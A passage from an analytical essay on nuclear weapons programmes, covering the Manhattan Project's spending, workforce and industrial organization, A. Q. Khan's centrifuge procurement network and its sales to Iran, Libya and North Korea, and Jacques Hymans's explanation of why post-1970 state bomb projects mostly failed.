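| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
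| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

The plants that produced uranium and plutonium took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money, though popular histories give most of their attention to Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of all spending was recorded as "plant" rather than "operations". The accounts don't define these terms, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs. If he is right, the government spent most of the money on a system for producing bombs, and the three it exploded in 1945 were only the first output. He thinks secrecy helped to hide this. The physics was the easiest part to declassify, so the government's first public account focused on it and left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

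The sum was large for one project, but Ord calculates that it equalled only nine days of American war spending. The country spent more on small-arms ammunition.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) draws on a once-secret personnel report. The contractors' workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and a graph in the report shows about 610,000 hirings up to the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 hirings up to August 1945, assuming that contractors replaced roughly 17% of their workers every month. Anybody who left and came back may be counted twice in these hiring totals.

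The total is so much larger than the peak mainly because people kept leaving. On the construction site at Hanford, turnover averaged 20% a month, and three workers resigned for each one the contractors dismissed. Many of those who resigned cited illness, another job or bad conditions, but only 2% complained about wages. With 20% monthly turnover, keeping a crew of 10,000 means hiring 2,000 people a month, or 24,000 a year. The managers also had to house and feed the newcomers in remote places, and could not tell most of them what they were building.

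### How the Army organized the work

President Roosevelt set up the government's first uranium committee in October 1939. Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources. In 1941 British researchers, who were ahead in the theory, sent the Americans a report on the prospects for a bomb. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results directly, and the two men pressed the case in Washington.

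The same report achieved nothing while it was in Briggs's files, but within months it helped persuade the government to act. The delay shows that good information is worth little to an organization that doesn't pass it on. The information still mattered because, according to Ord, the Americans had worked for two years without considering the kind of chain reaction that a uranium bomb needs, until the British told them about it.

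The Army began to take over in June 1942, and Leslie Groves took command that September. Over the next three years the programme spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

Money alone could not buy much in a war economy, because most factories already had military orders. The government gave each project a priority rating, which determined whose order suppliers filled first. In the month he was appointed, Groves obtained authority to give the project's orders the top rating, AAA, when necessary. The project's general rating was lower, AA-3, and rose to AA-1 only in July 1944. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's internal history, lists priorities staff at headquarters, in each area and at the contractors.

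In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, a letter to *Physics Today*, project veteran Bankoff (2004) recalls that only one machine in the world could make the long aluminium tubes the Hanford reactors needed. The Aluminum Company of America owned it and was using it to make wing parts for bombers. Three academics from Chicago arrived with a federal directive to stop that work and, after considerable effort, got the company to make the tubes. A state with the same drawings would have had to change the design if it had no such machine, or if its officials could not interrupt the owner's other work.

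The Army found substitutes for some scarce materials. One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used huge electromagnets, which would normally have had copper windings. Copper was short, so the Treasury lent the project thousands of tons of silver from its reserves to use instead. The Army later returned nearly all of it.

The project's first large stock of uranium owed more to luck. Edgar Sengier, the head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, had shipped more than a thousand tons of rich ore from the Congo to New York in 1940, and the Army bought it in September 1942. Ord judges that most of the wartime powers could obtain uranium fairly easily, but that getting it was a serious constraint for the Soviet Union and Japan. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

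Groves hired whole companies rather than recruiting engineers one at a time, so the staff already knew their managers, their colleagues and the firm's way of working. Stone and Webster, an engineering firm from Massachusetts, designed and built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photographic company Kodak, ran it. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, the most expensive in the project. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford. If teams and organizations have tacit knowledge of their own, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, then hiring companies let Groves obtain it without waiting for new teams to form.

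DuPont was extremely reluctant to take on such a large and speculative job, according to the page *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The government made the job easier to accept by carrying the financial risk. It reimbursed all of DuPont's costs, while the company gave up any patent rights, according to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. DuPont's fee was one dollar. The contract also let the company keep its people on its own pay scales, which were well above the government's, so good managers could join the project without giving up their salaries or their place in the firm.

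Much of the remaining work was ordinary administration on a very large scale. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) has chapters on land purchase, electric power, transport, health and safety, and the communities the Army built in three states.

The Army also paid for several routes to a bomb at once, because nobody knew which would work. Besides the reactors at Hanford, it built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and the two largest plants each cost at least a quarter of the whole budget. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite, the material that slows down neutrons in the Hanford reactors, proved unsuitable, but the project hardly used the heavy water during the war. Late in the war, the project's staff realized that the enrichment methods worked best at different stages, so they used some of the rival plants together.

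The project paid for many options but still dropped a good one, the gas centrifuge. Small teams got it working after the war, and Ord puts its efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods. He thinks the wartime engineers could have succeeded, but they committed too quickly to one basic design and considered only minor changes to it. A working design might have saved the United States much of the cost of Oak Ridge, but it is less clear that it would have saved time, since the Army would still have needed a company to manufacture and install the machines.

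To finish sooner, the project did research, design and construction at the same time. DuPont settled Hanford's design one part at a time so that builders could start before the whole design was complete. The Nuclear Museum writes that the company had no time for another pilot plant and that its engineers had to draw blueprints fast enough to stay ahead of the construction crews. The small reactor in Tennessee could not serve as a proper trial because it was cooled by air and the Hanford reactors by water. Building this way saves time as long as the early decisions are right or leave room for corrections.

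### DuPont's spare capacity

The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, had expected to direct the design of the production reactors. It employed some engineers, but they worked under the physicists. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) uses the diary of Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's liaison with Chicago, to describe how the company changed this arrangement.

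What DuPont's engineers found in Chicago alarmed them. They were used to plants that run continuously, but in one early plan, operators would run a reactor for a month and then take it apart by remote control to get at the fuel. Two senior men from the company questioned whether anybody could build the proposed production reactor, let alone operate it. Greenewalt decided that DuPont had to infiltrate the design work "in spite of the fact we aren't very welcome".

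Unlike most American chemical companies, DuPont normally designed, built and operated its own plants, so its designers had good reason to think about what would happen after construction. For safety reasons, the company moved the pilot reactor from a forest near Chicago to Tennessee, which upset the physicists who had planned it. Eugene Wigner, whose group designed the water-cooled reactor, thought his own people should guide every stage of the work, and he and Leo Szilard threatened to resign. Weinberg, Wigner's former assistant, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), a reply to Bankoff, that Wigner wanted a quick and dirty way to make plutonium and found DuPont needlessly slow.

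The engineers' judgement was not always better than the physicists'. When DuPont first reviewed the project in late 1942, its team had more confidence in electromagnetic uranium enrichment and in a heavy-water reactor than in the graphite design that succeeded at Hanford.

On one point, however, DuPont's caution proved valuable. It gave the Hanford reactors about a third more fuel channels than Wigner's design had, which some scientists complained was excessive, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first reactor started up in September 1944, and within hours it began to lose power and shut itself down. The physicists worked out that a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The spare channels let the operators add enough fuel to keep the reactor running, and Bankoff recalls that they needed nearly all of them.

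The participants disagree about whose idea the extra channels were. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, and says a margin of one-third was normal practice in chemical engineering. Weinberg replies that Wigner's group had planned a smaller reactor because uranium was scarce. He had heard that Fermi first suggested enlarging it and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. In a recollection from the Nuclear Museum, a colleague of Graves says the two of them proposed the change because they thought the smaller reactor would probably not reach its planned power. By then, parts for the smaller version were almost ready to ship.

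How much credit DuPont deserves depends on which version is right. If DuPont added the margin out of habit, its ordinary way of working protected the project from a problem that nobody at the company had to foresee. If Fermi suggested it, the idea came from a physicist, and DuPont accepted it and changed the order in time. Both may be partly true, but the accounts are recollections, some second-hand, and the two letters are part of an old quarrel between the company and the physicists. In either case, the spare channels were useful only because the project had by then obtained enough uranium to fill them.

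Bankoff believes the reactor might have been inoperable without the margin, and the war in the Pacific would then have gone very differently. The second claim is doubtful because the Hiroshima bomb used uranium from Oak Ridge, not plutonium from Hanford. Without the margin, though, the project might have had to modify or rebuild its reactors before making enough plutonium for a bomb.

The physicists were just as necessary to the rescue as the spare channels, because someone had to work out why the reactor was failing. DuPont had taken control of the work without losing the people who understood the reaction. It had arranged for senior Chicago scientists to be available when the first reactor started. By Johnston's count, the technical department at Hanford eventually had 1,009 people, including 275 engineers and 78 scientists, and half of its physics section had worked at the Chicago laboratory.

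### Was organization the bottleneck?

The timing suggests that organization was the bottleneck, at least at first. The United States had fine physicists and the world's largest industry in 1940, but its programme made little progress until the government reorganized it. However, within a few months in 1942 the project got a forceful manager in Groves, the authority to put its urgent orders first and almost unlimited money, and all three depended on Roosevelt's support. Nobody can say how much of the later progress was due to Groves's management and how much to that support.

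Gaps in the science would also have limited an earlier start. Chemists isolated plutonium only in early 1941, and Fermi did not demonstrate a chain reaction until the end of 1942. If Roosevelt had appointed Groves in 1939, Groves would have had no tested process to build a factory around. Better organization might have saved a year or so between the British report and the start of large-scale work, but probably not the whole three years.

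A scientific problem held up the project again in 1944. Measurements that spring and summer showed that the simple bomb design would not work with reactor-produced plutonium, when construction at Hanford was already far advanced. More labour there could not have solved this problem. Ord thinks that the alternative, implosion, would probably not have been ready in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The bottleneck for the plutonium bomb that year was therefore a working design, which depended on a few people's insight.

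Organization still affected how much time the project lost. A small group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion before anybody knew it would be essential. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, creating one division for the physics of the bomb and another for its explosives. Moving people to the new work would have taken longer if the laboratory had tied them to the original plan. Work on the uranium bomb continued in the meantime, so the government was not relying on implosion alone.

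Ord adds that the scientists may have been lucky not to see the difficulty sooner. If they had, they might have judged implosion too hard and given up on plutonium. By the time they found out, the government had committed to the plants, and the scientists had a strong reason to look for a solution.

Groves also had an industrial base that few other countries could match. In a memoir passage quoted by the blog Isegoria, he writes that Hanford had 45,000 construction workers at its peak and strained even DuPont, which had the government and much of American industry behind it. Yet the Oak Ridge plants used only about 0.9% of the country's electricity, according to records that Wellerstein cites. The same plants would have needed nearly all the electricity of a country with a hundredth of America's generating capacity, so an equally good manager there could not have repeated the project.

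Britain's experience also suggests that industrial capacity was the bottleneck. Its scientists were ahead of the Americans in theory in 1941, and its government had supported the work since 1940, but during the war it had little industry to spare and did not build its own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that the British reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every part of the project.

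The Soviet programme had Fuchs's plans but still seems to have needed about as many workers as the American one. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet Union employed about 600,000 people on its first bomb, roughly as many as the Americans had hired by the end of 1946. Later programmes that used centrifuges needed far smaller plants, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a state would need today.

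### Why Germany's project stayed small

Germany had a secret project in its war office by 1939, when the American committee was just starting. But the Germans never moved from research to industrial production. According to the notes to the Atomic Archive history, the project did not get beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942. The Department of Energy partly blames the German government, which largely failed to form a coherent strategy.

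The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organization, because the German scientists had technical problems too. Many of their Jewish colleagues had fled the Nazis, and some now worked for the Allies. The Germans also measured the quality of graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. Ord notes that the British made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them. Without that correction, the Germans had to rely on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

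Historians disagree about which of these problems mattered most. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation, blamed errors by the German scientists and the Nazi state's treatment of science. The journalist Thomas Powers argued that Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, deliberately held it back, a view many historians reject. Mark Walker, a historian of German science, puts more weight on the army's judgement in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Wellerstein likewise thinks the failure to reach industrial production mattered much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

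According to Walker, a correct measurement of graphite would have given Germany a working reactor sooner but not a bomb, because the government had no plan to build anything like Hanford. But the measurement error may have made such a plan less likely. In the United States, Greenewalt watched Fermi's reactor run on 2 December 1942, and DuPont's executive committee agreed to take on the plutonium project two weeks later. German scientists had no running reactor to show the officials who decided how much to spend.

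## Procurement networks: A. Q. Khan's suppliers and customers

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in about 1972. It had far less industry than the United States, where Leslie Groves could make factories put the Manhattan Project's orders first, so it had to buy from companies abroad, mostly in Europe. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, built a procurement network for this purpose in the 1970s and later used it to sell centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These customers differed greatly in their ability to use what they bought, so comparing them helps to separate the value of the equipment from the abilities of the buyer.

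### From importing to exporting

Before he returned to Pakistan, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a laboratory with contracts from Urenco, the British, German and Dutch company that enriches uranium for power stations. He gained access to secret design documents in 1974, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, a history of the centrifuge. A veteran of the European programme blamed this on the Dutch partner's rush to get a German machine running. By the time Khan left in 1975, he had design information on several centrifuges and knew which companies supplied the parts.

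Khan needed foreign companies as much as the designs. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, judge that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Khan had chosen a more difficult machine than the basic centrifuge that, in Kemp's view, nearly all states could build on their own. Foreign firms sold Pakistan equipment and materials, and in 2006 its weapons programme still depended on them for spare parts and instruments.

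Pakistan had its own laboratories and a government that backed their work for decades. Khan ran the enrichment laboratory, which eventually produced enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues published technical articles that included centrifuge information Western governments treated as secret. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that the articles served partly as advertising. Iran became the first major customer in 1987. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its first production centrifuge, the P-1, with a faster model, the P-2, so Khan had surplus P-1s to sell. A few years later he could offer a customer both the means to enrich uranium and a weapon design, apparently the one China had given Pakistan. He wanted to make a profit and keep his foreign partners in business, but he also resented Western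 controls on nuclear technology and sympathized with other Muslim countries.

When Khan confessed in 2004, he said he had acted without his government's knowledge, which many experts doubt. At a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Albright said he thought Pakistani officials had at some level supported the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but not the sales to Libya or most of those to Iran.

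### How the network worked

*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes the network's structure. Khan and several other leaders worked in Pakistan, which provided the designs and many of the early machines. Other leaders lived in Europe, Africa and Asia. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan in Dubai, was the chief organizer of the sales and managed the money. For the Libyan order, the network used about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the type of part it could make. Most of the goods passed through Dubai, the network's trading hub.

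A factory in Malaysia made 15% of the parts meant for Libya. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African firm built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and removes it. Because these companies mostly didn't know each other, the network offered a customer organizational know-how as well as machines.

Many of the people involved didn't know the whole plan. The Malaysian factory's owners seem not to have known what they were making. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, a 2006 article by George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, draws on the journalist Steve Coll's interview with Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly worked on the Libyan order. Geiges told Coll that he realized only after two years that the customers must be in the Middle East. He was three years from retirement and afraid of losing his job and part of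 his pension. Perkovich thinks most of the central suppliers were well-to-do Westerners who did it for the money.

European suppliers had become riskier to use by the 1990s. A German group of companies that had sold equipment to several secret nuclear programmes, including Pakistan's, reformed itself early in the decade, and governments were closing gaps in their export laws. Malaysia's export controls were still weak. In a review of Gordon Corera's *Shopping for Bombs*, Perkovich (2006) stresses that people could supply a nuclear programme without breaking international criminal law.

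Moving production to countries with lax export controls could reduce the network's legal risk, but it probably made good work harder to get, because those countries didn't necessarily have workshops that could make the most demanding parts. A South African firm tried to make rotors, the fast-spinning part of the P-2 centrifuge, and failed. The network still bought most of the machine tools for Libya from Europe.

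### How governments exposed it

American intelligence had penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on its way to Libya. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary by Daniel Salisbury for the British defence institute RUSI, recounts that the authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts made at the Malaysian factory. The Mail & Guardian reported that they missed another container of parts, which stayed on the ship and arrived in Libya in March 2004, months after Libya had given up its programme.

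The seizure gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show Libya without revealing their informants. Libya renounced nuclear weapons that December. Pakistan's government was reluctant to act against Khan, a national hero who ran a vital part of its own programme. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, warned President Musharraf in early 2004 that the United States would soon make the matter public, and Pakistan arrested Khan in February. He received a conditional pardon and stayed under house arrest. By 2006 Pakistan had detained many other people but prosecuted none, and it had not let foreign investigators question Khan in person.

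Knowledge of the customers depends partly on what each disclosed. Libya opened its programme to inspectors after renouncing it, and Albright and Hinderstein consider its account credible. Iran disclosed its purchases slowly and under pressure, while North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme.

### Iran: early purchases and slow results

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it started its centrifuge programme in 1985. In about 1987 it bought drawings and sample centrifuges from Khan's network. Iran said it declined an offer of items for making weapon parts. A much larger delivery in 1994 and 1995 included about 500 P-1 centrifuges that Pakistan had retired or that the network had commissioned from contractors. At best, these 500 could have produced about a quarter of the material needed for one bomb each year. Iran had the P-2 drawings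 by 1996, and it held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999.

In the first phase of the programme, which lasted until 1997, Iran was mainly trying to get a centrifuge to work. A second phase of building and mechanical testing lasted until 2002. The enrichment plant at Natanz was still under construction when IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, more than 15 years after Iran had acquired the drawings.

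Iran's delay was partly due to a lack of skill. According to *Learning to build the bomb* in Physics Today, Iran had all the materials it needed, but many of its centrifuges became unbalanced and destroyed themselves, and the Iranians at first had trouble finding out why. A supplier can ship parts with a drawing, but staff on site have to diagnose failures themselves.

Iran also had to work with inferior goods. Montgomery describes the P-1 as a weak centrifuge and says that the network supplied used and broken parts without quality control. According to him, Iran recognized that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. The delay therefore reflects both Iran's inexperience and the network's poor products, and we can't tell from this history how a more capable buyer would have done with the same parts.

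Iran did learn over time, and by 2023, according to RUSI, it had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of material. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have enriched uranium with centrifuges at all without the network, because the designs let it skip many difficult research steps, though nobody can check this directly. But Iran also spent years training people and building an industry, which the purchases alone would not have given it.

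### Libya: a complete plant on order

Libya became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s. A European expert helped, but Libya told the IAEA that it had failed to produce a working centrifuge, though its staff had gained some experience. Its purchases from Khan's network came in several stages:

- In 1997 it bought 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for another 200.
- In September 2000 it received two P-2s, one of which was unsuitable for enriching uranium.
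- It ordered 10,000 more P-2s and a workshop to make parts. The first parts for these machines arrived in December 2002.
- In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents for a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had not acted on them or even checked whether they were useful.

A plant with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges could have produced enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each machine has roughly a hundred different components, so the order meant about a million parts. The network promised a "turnkey" plant, ready for the buyer to switch on, along with training and continuing technical help. George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, recalled that his agency thought Khan had charged $100 million, but Libyan officials said they had understood the price to be $200 million.

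By December 2003 Libya had many P-2 centrifuge parts but could not have assembled even one complete machine, because the rotors had not arrived. When the IAEA examined the components and the workshop's equipment in January 2004, it found everything still in unopened boxes. The United States removed the equipment over the next few weeks.

### North Korea and the knowledge of who makes what

The evidence on North Korea comes mainly from Khan's statements and foreign intelligence. According to press reports cited by Nuclear Engineering International, Khan said he began negotiating in the 1980s and made the major shipments from the late 1990s. North Korea seems to have received designs and about two dozen centrifuges. A CIA report described a package similar to Libya's, perhaps including warhead designs, but North Korea denied receiving any, and China doubted in 2004 that North Korea was enriching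 uranium.

The doubt ended in 2010, when North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern-looking plant with what appeared to be about 2,000 centrifuges in operation. Montgomery thinks that North Korea chose better than Iran and Libya, because it based its programme on the P-2 and moved quickly to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so although the centrifuges could add to the number of its weapons, they did not bring forward the first one.

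Khan reportedly also gave North Korea a "shopping list" of the equipment it would need to make thousands more centrifuges, and Albright and Hinderstein believe that the country received lists of possible suppliers. A centrifuge part can be installed only once, but a reliable manufacturer's name remains useful for as long as the firm stays in business and is willing to sell. The lists are explicit knowledge and cost almost nothing to copy.

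Even so, a list is useful only to a buyer who can specify what it wants, arrange the purchase and tell whether the goods are adequate. Judging the goods is a serious problem in an illegal market, where a dissatisfied customer cannot go to court. Some of Khan's merchandise was so bad that he had to send replacements. In October 1990 an intermediary claiming to represent Khan offered Iraq's intelligence service a bomb design, help with enrichment and a company in Dubai that would obtain whatever else was needed. The Iraqi nuclear programme suspected a trap and advised asking for a sample. War broke out three months later, and Iraqi officials later told inspectors that no sample had come.

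Iran and North Korea have since relied heavily on their own purchasing, using methods that Khan developed for Pakistan. Libya paid the network to do almost everything. Iran and North Korea ended up with working plants and Libya did not, but this is weak evidence for the value of supplier knowledge, because Iran and North Korea also had more engineers and kept going for longer, while Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

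### Did Libya fail or stop?

After the network was exposed, some analysts thought it had changed the whole problem of nuclear proliferation. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, warned of developing countries supplying each other with nuclear technology outside the control of the established nuclear powers. Tenet reportedly called Khan "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden". Others concluded from the crates in Libya that the danger had been exaggerated, since a state that cannot use what it buys gains little from a better supplier.

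Albright and Hinderstein thought that if nobody had exposed the network and Libya had persisted, it could have finished the plant in about four or five years and then produced significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. Montgomery (2005), however, argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* that Iran, North Korea and Libya had all failed to shorten their development times significantly, because they lacked tacit knowledge. Khan later said that Iran and Libya had lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and technical knowledge. His opinion is well informed, but he also had a reason to play down the harm he had done.

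The unopened boxes don't show that the buyer was unable to assemble the centrifuges. The P-2 parts had been arriving for only about a year, and essential ones were missing. Even a capable buyer might have left them packed until the rest arrived.

The earlier purchases are better evidence of Libya's abilities. Libya had tried and failed to build centrifuges with expert help in the 1980s. In 1997 it bought 20 assembled machines, so it could start learning without waiting for parts. Six years later it had complete centrifuges and thousands of components but no operating enrichment plant, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. This suggests that Libya lacked absorptive capacity, although some of the machines were surplus and may have worked badly.

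Libya may also not have tried very hard. Montgomery suggests that its government may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away. Inspectors who arrive at the end of a programme would struggle to tell a lack of effort from a lack of competence. In his review of Albright's later book *Peddling Peril*, Leonard Weiss singled out the chapter on Libya as an example of the trouble with unnamed sources, who may want the facts to fit a particular story.

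The estimate of four or five years seems optimistic given the other customers' experience. Iran had been working from Khan's drawings for more than 15 years when inspectors saw its unfinished plant. Libya, however, was buying much more help than Iran had, including training and people to call when something went wrong. If the network had provided that help, its technicians could have made up for some of the expertise Libya's own people lacked. But the network had never delivered a complete plant to anyone, and it had not yet managed to make the rotors.

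Libya lacked at least a complete set of parts and people able to run the machines. The programme ended before the network had supplied all the parts, so nobody found out whether the lack of skilled operators would have stopped it. The plant would probably have taken considerably longer than planned, and it might never have worked well. This assessment is less alarming than the view in 2004, but the programme would still have been a serious risk over ten or fifteen years.

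Albright thought that a network as widespread as Khan's is difficult to organize and therefore rare, and RUSI found in 2023 that nothing quite like it had appeared in the twenty years since the seizure. Salisbury considers North Korea a possible successor because it has already exported a reactor to Syria, though Israel bombed the reactor before it was finished.

### Can foreign help slow a programme down?

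Montgomery argues that foreign nuclear assistance can leave a country worse off than if it had worked alone, and uses Khan's network as his main example. He chose it because, on the usual view, it is a case where the spread of technology should have helped recipients most. His argument has four main parts.

Urenco had abandoned Khan's centrifuge design before he stole it, and the plans he took were incomplete and inaccurate. They didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the design Pakistan finally used took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simple centrifuge themselves needed two years on average. Khan's network then supplied the same difficult design to Iran and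 Libya.

Second, people who receive a finished design may not learn what they would have learned by working it out, so when a machine fails, they have no experience of earlier failures to draw on. Montgomery describes this mechanism in the 2013 chapter *Stop Helping Me*.

A programme that buys its parts depends on the seller. Pakistan, Iran and Libya were all slow to start making their own, so export controls or the loss of a supplier could delay their programmes.

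Because the customers used much the same parts, investigators who understood one programme knew what to look for in the others. American and British agencies had followed the parts on the *BBC China* from the factory that made them. Arms Control Today reported that Iran blamed imported components for particles of enriched uranium that inspectors had found, but that an IAEA report of February 2004 appeared to cast doubt on this. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the machines later helped to sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the computer virus Stuxnet.

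The argument about exposure is the most convincing of the four, because it doesn't depend on guessing how fast a country would have worked alone. But exposure depended on intelligence agencies finding the network, and Khan sold centrifuges for about 16 years before governments stopped him.

The comparison of six years with two is harder to interpret. It compares a difficult centrifuge with simple ones, so it mainly shows that Khan's choice of machine slowed the work. Foreign help with a simple centrifuge might have saved time. The countries also differed in industry and training, and the average comes from countries that could do the work themselves.

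Montgomery observes that the states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it. If so, they would have been slow even without help, just as students who hire a good tutor may still get worse marks than students who don't. Showing that help does harm would require comparing similar countries with and without it, and there have been very few nuclear programmes to compare.

In his chapter of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* (2013), edited by Stulberg and Fuhrmann, he counts the Soviet Union, Britain and France as having succeeded without assistance. A reviewer of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* points out that all three drew on the wartime Allied project. Counting them as assisted would narrow the difference in speed, and might reverse it.

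The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who spoke at the same discussion as Albright in 2010, worries more about what he calls sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, than about low-level help with civil reactors. He and Montgomery could both be partly right. Help may persuade a country to start a programme it would not otherwise have attempted, but still make the work slower than if the country had used a simpler design of its own. North Korea's experience suggests that a recipient can avoid this delay by choosing the better model and soon learning to make the parts itself.

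## Why state programmes failed: management, technology or outside controls

Pakistan, Iran and Libya started their nuclear programmes decades after the first bombs, when far more of the science was public, yet none of them was quick. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took much longer than expected. He blames the way rulers managed their scientists. Other researchers put more weight on weak states, outside pressure or half-hearted leaders. Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that the technical task is easier than these failures imply.

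### How Hymans counts programmes

Hymans counts only dedicated projects, in which a state's leaders decided to build a bomb, and leaves out states that merely explored the idea. He measures each project's length from that decision. He counts a project as a success when the state first carries out a successful nuclear test or has usable weapons without one, and as a failure when the state abandons the goal. He took most of his list from a data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, but removed Argentina, having found that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. He dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure.

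| Project started | Succeeded (years taken) | Abandoned (years until abandonment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |

All seven early projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Another of the ten, Iran's, was still unresolved after 26 years when the list was compiled.

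The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be luck. Of the 16 projects with a known outcome, ten succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of all seven being among the successes would be about 1%. The 17-year average is much weaker evidence, because it comes from three projects that took 5, 18 and 29 years.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a project. Hymans classes Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as states that only explored the bomb, so he doesn't count them as early failures. He does count Yugoslavia as a later failure because President Tito explicitly ordered a bomb in 1974, although the project never amounted to anything and Singh and Way had classed it as exploration. Including Germany, Sweden and Switzerland would lower the early success rate from 7 out of 7 to 7 out of 10, and including Taiwan, which explored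 the bomb in the 1970s and 1980s, would lower the later rate from 3 out of 10 to 3 out of 11. The decline between the two periods would be smaller but still large. Hymans admits that all such lists are unreliable, but reports that the others he checked have the same trend.

### Why interference might cause failure

Inexperience does not explain the decline. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started with almost no experience of nuclear technology. Poverty does not explain it either, according to Hymans's 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, because the states that failed had a higher average income per person at the start than those that succeeded.

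In Hymans's own explanation, technical staff need ample resources, control over their own work and an emotional commitment to the project, usually through national pride. The people who understand a problem then make the decisions about it. In a state with strong institutions, a leader who wants to overrule the engineers has to break established rules, so he usually leaves them alone. But many developing countries are what Hymans, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, calls "neopatrimonial", meaning that a "big man" rules and officials expect him to interfere. Technical decisions then start to be made for political convenience, flatterers rise above committed professionals, and the staff lose their motivation. A ruler who badly wants a bomb tends to interfere more, which can delay it.

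China seems to contradict this. Mao Zedong's government was as neopatrimonial as most, yet it tested a bomb in 1964 after only nine years, three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. China's nuclear submarine project did not have the same protection, and Mao's Cultural Revolution badly disrupted it.

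McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013) contains reviews of the book and a reply from Hymans. Critics there were not fully convinced. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union was also neopatrimonial, yet its bomb project was the second fastest in history. Gaurav Kampani added that China's development of submarine missiles remained slow long after Mao. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people can overcome. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, since an outsider can see what kind of government a country has but not whether its bomb project has a leader like General Nie.

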